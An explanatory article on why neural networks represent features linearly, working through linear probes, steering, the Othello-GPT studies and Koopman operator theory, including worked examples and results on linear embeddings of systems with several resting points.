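# Whether linear representations in neural networks reflect structure in the world or in the architecture

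## What a linear representation is, and what could explain it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes another list, called its activations. If a layer has 512 activations, their values specify a point in a space with 512 axes, called the layer's activation space. Every input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a string of game moves, therefore has its own point in that space. Engineers don't choose what the axes mean. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are good, and any information about the input that later layers depend on must be recoverable from the input's point.

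A weighted sum of a network's activations is often enough to recover whether a film review is favourable, the latitude of a named city or the release date of a book. Such properties of the input, or of the situation it describes, are called features. Deep networks don't obviously have to represent features so simply. They are nonlinear, so they could in principle store a city's latitude in any form that later layers could decode.

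One explanation for linear representations is that the system being modelled has coordinates in which it behaves linearly, and a network that models it well ends up with those coordinates. Rival explanations attribute the linearity to the network's own linear parts, the way people train it, or the statistics of its training data. The cause matters in practice because linearity that comes from the world should survive a change of network design, but could disappear if it came from the design itself.

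### Reading a direction and adding one

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite this vector. They add to it:

next x = x + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token's position to another's. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a pair of matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is a standard reference for this picture.

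To test whether a layer carries a feature, a researcher freezes the network, collects the layer's activations for many labelled inputs, and fits a linear probe, which has one weight per activation plus a constant. Suppose a layer has three activations, and a probe for favourable reviews has the weights d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a constant of zero. If a favourable review produces the activations (2, 1, 5), the probe outputs 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. If an unfavourable review produces (−1, −0.5, 5), the probe outputs −1. The weights form an arrow in the same space as the activations, which is why people speak of a feature's "direction".

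Steering uses d to change the activations rather than to read them. Adding three times d to the hostile review's activations gives (0.8, 1.9, 5), which raises the reading to 2, the same as the warm review's. The third activation doesn't change. In general, adding α times d raises the reading by α times the squared length of d, which is 1 here. This is arithmetic and would hold for any vector. The experiment tests whether the later layers, starting from the shifted activations, produce the output they would have produced for a warm review.

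Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, pointed out that probes and steering vectors have no obvious connection to each other. He also considered an older notion, in which the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". A direction could in principle pass one of these three tests and fail the others. Veitch argued that the softmax at a language model's output connects them, provided angles are measured in a suitable way. His argument concerns the last layer, next to the unembedding. For earlier layers, experiments are still needed to determine whether a direction that can be used to read a feature can also be used to control it.

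### The hypothesis, and how to make it testable

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak form, in which some are.

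The strong form already faces counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because its defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". Even so, the survey counts 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis in order to justify a linear method.

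The survey replaces the general question with claims about a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. Each claim must also specify whether it concerns formation or use. Formation means that some matrix W and constant b exist such that W times the activations plus b matches the feature, with an average error over the dataset below a stated tolerance. Use means that when an experimenter edits the representation, the network's output changes in the way the edited feature would require. A probe provides evidence about formation, and an intervention such as steering provides evidence about use. A network can carry information that its later layers ignore, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

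This makes each claim falsifiable but narrow. Even many confirmed claims about particular features would not explain why features are linear. Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why linearity appears for some combinations of model, layer, feature and dataset but not others.

Even within one such combination, "linear" can mean different things. In its *Circuits Updates* (2024), the AI company Anthropic argued that the important property is mathematical, namely that features combine by addition and scale with intensity. By this definition, a linear feature can take up one dimension or several. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish storing features linearly from recovering them with a linear map. If at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough to store all m as directions, but only if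 the decoder may be nonlinear. A linear probe can therefore do badly on features that are stored as directions in the activations.

A linear probe can also do well for uninteresting reasons. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) scrambled two hidden numbers through a fixed set of random waves and fed the result to a small network. Even without training, the network's features let a linear probe recover both numbers almost perfectly once the layer was about 100 units wide. Given enough random nonlinear functions of a quantity, some weighted sum of them will approximate it.

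They therefore propose stricter tests. One reverses the probe and measures how much of the variation in the activations the hidden numbers can predict. In the untrained network the share levelled off near 20%. In a trained network 1,024 units wide it was 78%, and it rose to 99% when training also penalised large weights (weight decay). The ordinary probe scored a perfect 1.000 on both trained versions. Their other tests check whether the features line up with the directions of greatest variation, and whether a probe fitted under one set of conditions still works under another. Low scores on these tests rule out a representation in which the chosen features dominate, but a feature encoded faithfully along a curve will also score low.

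### The Othello case

The best-known dispute over a linear representation concerns a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips every opposing disc that it traps in a straight line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream to predict a legal next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only sequences of square names such as "C5", with no board and no rules. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization does not explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they retrained the network without any games that began with one of the four possible openings,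 a quarter of the game tree.

They then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% error on an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe cut the error to 1.7%, but hardly helped on the untrained network. Li and colleagues also edited the activations with gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. The network therefore appeared to represent the board nonlinearly and to use that representation to predict moves.

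Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. Because Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both sides, they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of by colour. Their linear probes for black and white were between 62.2% and 75.0% accurate, depending on the layer. Linear probes for mine and yours were 90.9% accurate at the earliest layer and 99.6% at the best layer, which was slightly higher than the best nonlinear probe for colour. A linear probe on an untrained network reached at most 37%.

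Both results can be true of one network. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m and t have the same sign. Suppose a linear probe tries to detect black discs with a score am + bt + c. The scores for the two black cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases. No choice of a, b and c can therefore put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. This means a linear probe can't reliably detect colour in a network that stores ownership and turn as directions but doesn't store their product separately. A nonlinear probe can, because it can compute the product itself. The colour probe's 75% accuracy presumably comes largely from telling empty squares from occupied ones, for which a linear function of the moves is enough.

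Steering experiments gave evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, over 1,000 test positions. Without intervention, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average. The earlier gradient-based editing reduced that to 0.12, and plain vector addition to 0.10. For erasing a disc, the corresponding figures were 2.73, 0.11 and 0.02. From about the middle of the game, the network often settles on the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read, so the board representation doesn't fully explain how the network works. But editing it still changed the predicted moves in those late positions.

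Whether a representation is linear depends on how one describes the feature. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with Newton's law of gravitation, in which force depends on the square of the distance between two bodies. If a network had a neuron whose activation equaled the squared distance, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in the law.

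With enough freedom to relabel, almost anything becomes linear. The Othello result avoids this problem because the new label has independent support from the rules of the game. Swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so they depend on which discs belong to the player to move, not on which are black or white.

### Four places to look for the cause

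The rules of Othello single out ownership, which explains why the network represents ownership rather than colour. They do not explain why it represents ownership as a direction, so the result does not show that the linear form comes from the world. Nanda and colleagues offered a one-sentence guess about the architecture, that matrix multiplication makes it easy for each neuron to pick out its own subset of linear features, and left a complete explanation to later work.

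Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) develop that guess into an argument in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They argue that because attention heads and the unembedding read the residual stream through matrices, any feature that passes through one of them must occupy the same subspace in every context. They contrast this with the explanation that training a model to predict the next token by gradient descent itself favours linear structure.

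The statistics of the training data are a fourth candidate, easily confused with the structure of the world. A network learns only from a sample of the world, and how often things appear in that sample can differ from how often they occur in the world. Lee and colleagues cite work on two language models that represented the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the relation between a company and its chief executive. The linear relations were those whose members often occur together in the training text. Companies have chief executives just as countries have capitals, so the difference must come from the text.

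An early informal list by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, from 2023, covers most of these explanations. He suggested that the world's useful abstractions may themselves be linear, though he added a "why?" in brackets. He also suggested that training might favour simple solutions and linear ones are simple, or that linear codes might generalise and compress better on large and varied data. Other possibilities on his list are that engineers have settled on nearly linear components because those train well, and that large networks move so little from their random starting point that a linear approximation describes them. His last suggestion, which falls outside the four candidates, is that people may notice only the linear features because their tools find only those. A later post, *Learning linear representations through implicit subspace selection* (2023), considers explanations based on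 the optimiser. It notes that training may well prefer "flat" solutions, which occupy more of the space of possible weights, but that it is unclear why flat solutions should have linear representations.

The candidates come apart when an experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest.

| Cause of linearity | World kept, architecture changed | Architecture kept, world changed |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The same features stay linear | Linear features appear only if the new world has linear coordinates |
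| The architecture | Features lose their linearity where linear parts no longer read them | Whatever the linear parts read is linear, in any world |
| The objective and optimiser | Linearity stays for as long as the loss and the optimiser do | Linearity stays, on the same condition |
| The data statistics | Linearity stays if the data do | Linearity follows the frequencies in the new data |

A sharper test of the role of data statistics would keep the world and the architecture the same but sample the world differently. Li and colleagues came close to this by training a second Othello-GPT on championship games. The rules were the same, but the best nonlinear probe of the board had an error rate of 9.4%, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random play. However, there were only about 140,000 championship games, compared with 20 million random ones, so the gap may be due as much to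 the amount of data as to the kind.

Clean comparisons between architectures are just as hard to find. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that all of them recovered the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy and with very similar features. We would expect this if the same world produces the same representation in different networks, but the architectural explanation predicts it too, because all seven models are transformers and share the linear components on which that explanation relies.

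Saurez and colleagues replaced the linear output layer of a small transformer with an MLP and trained the network on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states managed about 20%. Linear readability had mostly disappeared even though the task was the same, as the architectural explanation predicts but an explanation based only on structure in the world does not. With some random starting points, however, the network still arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. Something other than the output layer must have favoured the circle in those runs, perhaps the arithmetic, the optimiser or the linear parts that remained inside the network.

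More than one of these explanations could be true. The world might determine which features are useful to represent, while the architecture determines the format in which the network represents them. This is a reasonable interpretation of Othello-GPT.

### Readout and evolution

The explanation from the world is also ambiguous, because a system can "behave linearly" in two senses. A quantity has a linear readout if it is a weighted sum of the activations at a single moment, and this is all that a probe measures. A set of quantities has linear evolution if their values at the next moment are a fixed matrix times their current values.

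Suppose a system squares its state x at every step: 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256. A network that holds x on one of its axes has a linear readout of x, but no fixed multiplier takes each value to the next. The base-2 logarithm of x doubles at every step: −1, −2, −4, −8. A network that held the logarithm on an axis would have a linear readout of something that also evolves linearly. The two networks would represent the same system in different coordinates, much as ownership and colour are different coordinates for an Othello board. The Koopman operator, which *Information Shapes Koopman Representation* (2025) traces to work from 1931, extends this change of coordinates to nonlinear systems in general.

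The board state can be read linearly from Othello-GPT's activations, but it does not evolve linearly from move to move. Write +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, as before. When the turn passes, the two labels swap, so an untouched disc changes sign, which a matrix can do. A captured disc also changes owner, so its sign stays the same. But a move captures the opposing disc beside it only if one of the mover's own discs closes the line further along. If the neighbouring disc already belongs to the mover, the squares beyond it don't affect it. A weighted sum cannot make one square matter only when another has a particular value, so no fixed matrix can carry these values from one position to the next, even for a known move. A list with one entry for every possible arrangement of the board, set to 1 for the current arrangement and 0 for the rest, would evolve linearly. However, that list could need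 as many as 3⁶⁴ entries, about 3 × 10³⁰, and the residual stream has 512 dimensions.

The explanation that linear representations reflect structure in the world is most precise when it concerns how a system changes over time. In this version, the system has a manageable set of quantities that a fixed matrix updates at each step, and a network trained to predict the system learns to represent them because they make prediction easy. A probe at a single moment cannot test this. The experimenter also has to check that the same matrix maps the quantities read at each step to those read at the next.

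## How Koopman theory makes nonlinear dynamics linear

Taking logarithms turns repeated squaring into repeated doubling, which is a linear operation. Koopman theory is a general framework for changes of coordinates like this one. It describes a system by how its measurable quantities change.

### The operator

The state of a system is a list of numbers that determines its future, such as the angle and velocity of a pendulum. In discrete time, a rule F takes each state x to the next state, F(x). In continuous time, a differential equation gives the state's rate of change, and solving it over a duration t gives a rule that takes each state to the one a time t later. These rules, one for each t, make up the system's flow. Fixing t at a value such as one second gives a single rule F, as in discrete time.

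An observable is any function g that assigns a number to each state. The pendulum's angle is an observable. So are its energy, the cosine of its angle, and the function that equals 7 whatever the pendulum does. The Koopman operator K turns one observable into another:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

Measuring Kg now gives the same number as waiting one step and then measuring g. In the squaring system, F(x) = x². If g(x) = x, then (Kg)(x) = x². If g(x) = log₂ x, then (Kg)(x) = log₂(x²) = 2 log₂ x, so K doubles this observable.

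K is linear whatever F is. For any observables g and h and any numbers a and b,

(K(ag + bh))(x) = (ag + bh)(F(x)) = a g(F(x)) + b h(F(x))

= a (Kg)(x) + b (Kh)(x)

The proof that K is linear uses only the definition of K and the meaning of adding two functions. F only determines the point at which the functions are evaluated, so K is linear even when F is nonlinear.

Squaring is still nonlinear on states, because doubling x quadruples the next state. K is linear only in how it acts on observables. Measuring 2x instead of x doubles both the current reading and the next one.

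Engineers often linearise a system by approximating F with a straight line near a point where the system is at rest. This works only close to that point. Hong, Colbrook and colleagues (2026) stress in *Finding Koopman Invariant Subspaces via Personalized PageRank* that K is exact everywhere, but that this exactness requires more dimensions. A state may consist of two numbers, but the functions of those numbers, on which K acts, form a space with infinitely many dimensions.

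*Hamiltonian Systems and Transformations in Hilbert Space* (Koopman, 1931) introduced the operator for the frictionless systems of classical mechanics. According to *Koopman Operator, Geometry, and Learning* (Mezić, 2020), the success of operators in quantum theory prompted Koopman to treat classical mechanics the same way. The idea attracted little interest for decades, and Mezić found only about 100 citations of the paper between 1931 and 1990. Most later citations date from after 2000, when researchers extended the theory to systems with friction and learned to estimate the operator from data.

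### Eigenfunctions and invariant subspaces

An eigenfunction of K is an observable φ, not zero everywhere, that K only multiplies by a constant:

Kφ = λφ

The constant λ is its eigenvalue. After n steps, φ is λⁿ times its starting value, so predicting it any number of steps ahead takes one multiplication. In the squaring system, log₂ x is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 2. A quantity that never changes, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum, is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1.

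In continuous time, an eigenfunction φ changes at a rate μφ, where μ is a constant. After a time t, φ is e^(μt) times its starting value. It decays if μ is negative and rotates in the complex plane if μ is imaginary.

Products of eigenfunctions are eigenfunctions too. If K multiplies φ by λ and ψ by κ, it multiplies φψ by λκ. The square of log₂ x therefore has eigenvalue 4, and its cube has eigenvalue 8. A system with one nontrivial eigenfunction has infinitely many, but the powers of an eigenfunction add no information about the state.

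Weighted sums of eigenfunctions are also easy to predict. If g = 3φ + 5ψ, then g after n steps is 3λⁿφ + 5κⁿψ. But Berger and Jungers (2026), in *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation*, caution that some systems have too few eigenfunctions to express every observable as such a sum, or none that are useful.

A finite list of observables evolves linearly if K turns each member into a weighted sum of the members, even if the members are not eigenfunctions. The weights form a matrix that takes the list's current values to its next values. The set of all weighted sums of the list is called an invariant subspace, because applying K to any observable in the set gives an observable in the set. Any finite list of eigenfunctions spans an invariant subspace, and the list's matrix has the eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

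Whether a list closes in this way depends on which functions it starts with. In the squaring system, a list that contains x must also contain x², because that is the next value of x, and then x⁴, x⁸ and so on forever. The system therefore looks infinite-dimensional when described by powers of x. But a list that contains only the coordinate log₂ x is already complete, because squaring x doubles log₂ x, and x can be recovered by raising 2 to that power.

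### A parabola straightened by one extra coordinate

In *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2015), Brunton, Brunton and colleagues worked through a system with two state variables:

x₁′ = m x₁

x₂′ = k(x₂ − x₁²)

The prime denotes a rate of change over time. When m = −0.1 and k = −1, x₁ shrinks slowly towards zero, while x₂ moves quickly towards the current value of x₁². On a graph of x₂ against x₁, trajectories move quickly up or down until they are near a parabola, then slowly along it to the origin. Mathematicians call such a curve a slow manifold.

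The square makes the system nonlinear. The remedy is to treat the square as a third coordinate. Let y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ and y₃ = x₁². The equation for x₂ becomes y₂′ = k y₂ − k y₃, which is linear. The new coordinate needs an equation of its own, and the chain rule supplies it:

y₃′ = 2x₁ x₁′ = 2m x₁² = 2m y₃

Nothing outside the list appears, so the list is complete:

```
| y₁′ |   | m   0    0  |   | y₁ |
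| y₂′ | = | 0   k   −k  | × | y₂ |
| y₃′ |   | 0   0   2m  |   | y₃ |
```

These are the original equations with no approximation. The observables x₁ and x₁² are already eigenfunctions, with rates m and 2m. The remaining eigenfunction has the form x₂ − b x₁². Its rate of change is k x₂ − (k + 2mb) x₁², which is k times the function itself when b = k/(k − 2m). For the chosen numbers, b = −1/(−1 + 0.2) = 1.25. A direct check gives

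(x₂ − 1.25 x₁²)′ = −x₂ + x₁² + 0.25 x₁² = −(x₂ − 1.25 x₁²)

where the 0.25 comes from −1.25 times −0.2, the rate at which x₁² decays. The function shrinks at rate 1, wherever the system starts.

This solves the nonlinear equations outright. Suppose the system starts at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The eigenfunction starts at 1 − 1.25 × 4 = −4 and is −4e^(−t) at time t, while x₁² is 4e^(−0.2t). Therefore

x₂ = 5e^(−0.2t) − 4e^(−t)

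which climbs from 1 to a peak of about 2.83 and then dies away. The number 1.25 also has a simple meaning. As the eigenfunction goes to zero, trajectories settle onto the parabola x₂ = 1.25 x₁², slightly above the x₁² that x₂ is chasing, because its target keeps falling and x₂ lags behind.

The list closed after one addition because x₁ has a linear equation of its own. In the one-variable system x′ = −x + x², by contrast, no finite list of powers is complete, because the rate of change of x² involves x³, that of x³ involves x⁴, and so on. Yet for x below 1, the observable x/(1 − x) decays at exactly rate 1, and its value determines x. A researcher who tried only powers would wrongly conclude that the system has no finite linear description.

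### A cycle

Both systems so far end at rest. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, give an example that never stops moving. Its state is a point in the plane, and its equations are simplest in terms of the point's distance r from the origin and its angle θ:

r′ = r − r³

θ′ = 1

From any starting point except the origin, the state spirals towards the circle of radius 1 and then goes round it forever, at one radian per unit of time. This attracting loop is called a limit cycle. Linear systems don't have limit cycles, because scaling one closed orbit up or down gives another, so none of them attracts its neighbours. Even so, this system can be described in linear coordinates.

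It has three: u = cos θ, v = sin θ and w = r⁻² − 1. Because θ grows at rate 1, the cosine changes at rate −sin θ and the sine at rate cos θ. For w, the chain rule gives w′ = −2r⁻³(r − r³) = −2(r⁻² − 1). The result is

u′ = −v

v′ = u

w′ = −2w

The variable w evolves linearly, even though the radius r does not. A state that starts at r = 0.1 has w = 99. After three units of time, w has shrunk by a factor of e⁶ to about 0.25, so r is about 0.90.

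The linear system in u, v and w has closed orbits of every size. But u and v are a cosine and a sine, so u² + v² = 1, and the states of the original system correspond only to points on a cylinder. Only one of the closed orbits lies on that cylinder, and all other trajectories on the cylinder converge to it. The point r = 0 has to be left out because it has no angle and r⁻² is infinite there.

The angle needs two coordinates because θ alone would have to jump from 2π back to 0 once per lap. The cosine alone has no jump, but it takes the same value twice per lap, once while rising and once while falling, so its current value does not determine its next one. The current values of the cosine and sine together determine the next values of both. With complex numbers, the single observable u + iv is an eigenfunction with rate i, but storing it still takes two real numbers. If networks use coordinates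 of this kind, a repeating quantity should appear in activation space as a circle in a plane. The circles for days of the week and for arithmetic modulo 97 would then count as linear structure, at least under Anthropic's multidimensional definition.

Linear dynamics do not guarantee that a linear probe can recover the original coordinates exactly. In this example, the original horizontal coordinate is x₁ = u/√(1 + w), which is not a weighted sum of u, v and w. If a network stored these three numbers along three directions, its dynamics would be linear, but a linear probe for x₁ would still make errors. In the parabola example, the same probe would be exact because x₁ and x₂ are themselves among the stored numbers.

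### When the next state is random

Many systems that networks model, text among them, do not have a single next state. Then g at the next step has no definite value either, so K's definition fails. The usual replacement takes an average. Write z for the current state and z′ for the next state (here the prime is not a rate of change). The stochastic Koopman operator T is

(Tg)(z) = E[g(z′) | z]

the expected value of g at the next step, given the current state. T is linear for the same reason as before, plus the fact that the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If the current state contains everything relevant to the future, applying T n times gives the expected value of g after n steps, as *Beyond expectations* (2023) sets out. When nothing is random, T and K are the same operator.

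Suppose that z′ is half of z plus random noise, with average 0 and variance 3. Then

T(z) = 0.5z

T(z²) = 0.25z² + 3

The observable z is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5. In a deterministic system, z² would also be an eigenfunction, because products of eigenfunctions are eigenfunctions. That rule can fail when the system is random. Here the noise adds 3 to the expected value of z² at every step, so the list of observables needs a constant. The list 1, z and z² is complete, and z² − 4 is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.25.

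T predicts only averages, so learning more about the future distribution requires adding functions such as z² to the list. If z is 2 now, applying T to z gives its expected next value, 1, but not the spread around it. Applying T to z² gives 4, and subtracting the square of the expected value of z gives the variance, 3. *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems* (2026) uses the general form of this property, which is that applying the operator to the mth power of a variable gives the mth moment of its future distribution.

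If the system has finitely many states, T is a table of transition probabilities. For example, if the states are sunny and rainy, an observable is a pair of numbers, one for each state, and T is the two-by-two table of probabilities for tomorrow's weather given today's.

### Why the theorem says nothing about the world

The proof that K is linear assumed nothing about F, so it holds for pendulums, the weather, Othello, and even a scrambling function that a cryptographer designed to have no usable structure. Because all of these systems have a linear description, the existence of one cannot explain why a network represents some systems linearly and not others.

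It is easy to see how the linearity can be empty. Take any observable g and write down its entire future:

g(x), g(F(x)), g(F(F(x))), …

One step later, each number has moved one place to the left. This shift is a linear operation, so the infinite list evolves linearly in every deterministic system. But filling in the list requires already knowing every future value of g, so the difficulty of predicting the system has moved from the dynamics into the observables. Giving each possible Othello position its own entry did the same thing in finite form, with the rules of the game stored in an impossibly large table.

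A short list of observables can also be uninformative. Liu and colleagues point out that a constant function evolves linearly in any system and contains no information about it. Other observables give partial information. Brunton, Budišić and colleagues (2021), in *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems*, discuss a frictionless particle that moves in a landscape with two valleys. Its energy is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, but a particle in the left valley can have the same energy as one in the right valley.

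The claim that a system is "really linear in the right coordinates" therefore requires a list of observables that is short and from which the state can be recovered. For a neural network, short means no longer than the width of a layer, and in practice much shorter than the number of distinct states the system can be in. A list that meets both conditions is a linear embedding of the system. The parabola and the cycle each have one with three observables, but some systems have none, so the claim can be false.

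The second condition is stricter than necessary for some purposes. A network trained to predict only part of a system's behaviour does not need to keep the rest, so a short list is enough if it determines the quantities the network predicts. Without that requirement, the constant function would qualify.

### Estimating the operator from data

Nobody has the equations for most systems of interest, and a network's activations come as recordings. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which Peter Schmid developed to analyse fluid flows, estimates a matrix from recordings alone. The researcher collects pairs of states one step apart, then uses least squares to find the matrix A for which A times the earlier state is closest to the later state, on average over the pairs. The eigenvalues of A estimate eigenvalues of K.

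A snapshot of a fluid may contain a million measurements, so A would have a trillion entries. DMD therefore compresses the snapshots to their few strongest patterns of variation and fits a much smaller matrix to the compressed data.

The method uses the raw measurements as its observables, which may be the wrong ones. Suppose a researcher records two steps of the squaring system, from 1/2 to 1/4 and from 1/4 to 1/16. The best single multiplier for x is 0.45, which gives 0.225 and 0.1125 where the true values are 0.25 and 0.0625. For the next step, it predicts about 0.028, but the true value is 1/256, or about 0.004. If the researcher takes logarithms before fitting, the best multiplier for log x is exactly 2, and the prediction is correct at every later step.

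Least squares returns a matrix whether or not the data evolve linearly. The evidence for linear evolution is a low prediction error, preferably over many steps and on trajectories not used in the fit.

*A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley, 2014) extended the method to observables chosen by the researcher. In extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD), the researcher picks a dictionary of functions, such as all polynomials up to some degree, evaluates them on both snapshots of every pair, and fits the matrix to these values. If the dictionary spans an invariant subspace, the fit to deterministic data is exact. Otherwise, K maps some dictionary functions to functions that aren't linear combinations of the dictionary, and the matrix gives the closest approximation the dictionary allows.

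The same procedure works on random data, where it estimates T. But a poor fit could then mean either that the dictionary is incomplete or that the system is noisy, because even a perfect dictionary leaves the scatter of individual outcomes around their average. Measurement noise, by contrast, systematically biases DMD's eigenvalues, and collecting more data does not remove the bias, according to the 2021 review by Brunton and colleagues.

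Hong and colleagues list several reasons why a larger dictionary is not always better: the fit becomes unstable when there are many functions and little data, the result is harder to interpret, and the extra functions can produce eigenvalues unrelated to K. They also prove that any part of a dictionary that spans an invariant subspace leaves a block of zeros in the matrix, even when the rest of the dictionary is badly chosen and the data are finite. Suppose the dictionary for the squaring system contains x, x² and log₂ x. The next value of x² is x⁴, which isn't in the dictionary, so the weights for x² are a compromise. But log₂ x spans an invariant subspace by itself, so its weights are exactly 0, 0 and 2, given enough distinct data points.

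To find these blocks, Hong and colleagues treat the weights as links between observables and apply PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. The researcher names the observables that matter most, and the algorithm ranks the others by how strongly the named ones depend on them. On several standard nonlinear systems, including the two-valley particle and the chaotic Lorenz equations, the method found small dictionaries that predicted accurately.

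A neural network can also learn the dictionary, so the researcher doesn't have to guess it. The main difficulty, according to Berger and Jungers, is that if training rewards only linear evolution, the network can make every observable zero, and zero evolves linearly without any error. Most methods prevent this by requiring that the state be recoverable from the observables, often by training a second network to reconstruct it. Berger and Jungers object that the number of observables must then grow with the dimension of the system. They instead start with a set of different observables and repeatedly apply an estimate of K to them, keeping them distinct, so that the slowest-decaying ones dominate.

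## Which systems have a finite set of linear coordinates

Some systems, unlike the parabola and the cycle, may have no short list of linear coordinates. Systems that can come to rest in more than one place are hard cases, such as a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. Researchers disagreed about these systems for several years.

### The dispute over several resting points

In the same paper as the parabola example, Brunton and colleagues claimed that a system with several resting points, meaning states that do not change, has no finite invariant subspace that includes the state variables. They reasoned that a finite linear system has only one resting point, so no continuous change of coordinates can turn it into a system with several. They allowed that linear coordinates might cover a resting point's basin, which is the set of all states that end up there. Others made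 the broader claim that systems with several resting points have no smooth linear embedding, whether or not it includes the state variables.

The reasoning has a gap, because some linear systems have a line of resting points. For example, if u′ = v and v′ = 0, every state with v = 0 is a resting point. A linear embedding also usually has more dimensions than the original system, so the original system's states fill only part of the linear space. That part might cross the line of resting points exactly two or three times.

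Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with the system

x′ = x(1 − x²)/(1 + x²)

which rests at −1, 0 and 1. Positive states move towards 1 and negative states towards −1. A state of exactly 0 stays there, but the slightest push sends it away. Between resting points, ln|x/(1 − x²)| rises at a rate of exactly 1, so it works as a clock. The resting points divide the line into four intervals, numbered 1 to 4. Within each interval, Liu and colleagues set v to the interval's number and u to v times the clock reading, apart from a constant. At a resting point, they set v to 0 and u to x. Then u′ = v and v′ = 0 everywhere, and no two states share the same u and v.

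The drawback is that u jumps at x = 1. The clock reading grows without limit as x approaches 1, but u is only 1 at that point. The construction also works for any one-variable system with finitely many resting points whose solutions exist for all time, so having such a coordinate doesn't make this system special. Bakker, Nowak and Rosenthal published an earlier discontinuous example in 2019 and conjectured that linear coordinates might exist for such systems but have to jump at the boundaries between basins.

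*Linearizability of Flows by Embeddings* (Kvalheim and Arathoon, 2023) later gave a smooth example, a sphere that rotates about its axis at constant speed. The two poles are isolated resting points, and every other point on the surface moves in a circle. Yet the three spatial coordinates of each point evolve linearly, because a rotation can be written as a matrix.

Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, then found examples on an ordinary plane, a less unusual state space than a sphere. They started from a linear system in three dimensions, x′ = y, y′ = x and z′ = 0. It has one resting point at each height z, and the other trajectories at that height run along hyperbolas or straight lines. They took the flat planes at heights 0 and 1, cut the same quarter out of each, and joined the cut edges with a smooth curved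 sheet made of whole trajectories. The result is a bent copy of the plane that contains exactly two resting points and that trajectories never leave. A related example with 20 observables includes the state variables among them, so even the original, narrower claim is false.

### Why continuous coordinates usually merge the resting points

These smooth examples turned out to be exceptions. Liu and colleagues proved a theorem about limit sets. A trajectory's limit set consists of the states it keeps returning arbitrarily close to as time goes on, and may be a resting point, a cycle or a chaotic attractor. The theorem has four conditions:

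- A continuous path within the state space connects any two states.
- Every trajectory stays in a bounded region and does not approach a missing edge of the state space.
- The system has more than one limit set, but no more than one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- The observables are continuous.

Under these conditions, any finite list of observables that evolves linearly takes the same set of values on every limit set, so the list cannot determine the system's state.

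The proof relies on the fact that every basin in a linear system includes its own edge. Bounded trajectories of a linear system that start close together stay close together. A state on the edge of a basin has neighbours inside it that are arbitrarily close, so it must end up where they do. This fails in the nonlinear example, where 0 is on the edge of the basin of 1 but never moves towards 1.

If a list of continuous observables evolves linearly, it maps each limit set to a limit set of the linear system and each basin into the corresponding basin. The basins of the linear system then divide the image of the state space into separate pieces, each of which contains its own boundary. The image is connected because the state space is connected and the observables are continuous. A theorem that Wacław Sierpiński published in 1918 shows that if a connected image is divided into countably many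 such pieces, there can be only one piece. All the limit sets must therefore have the same image.

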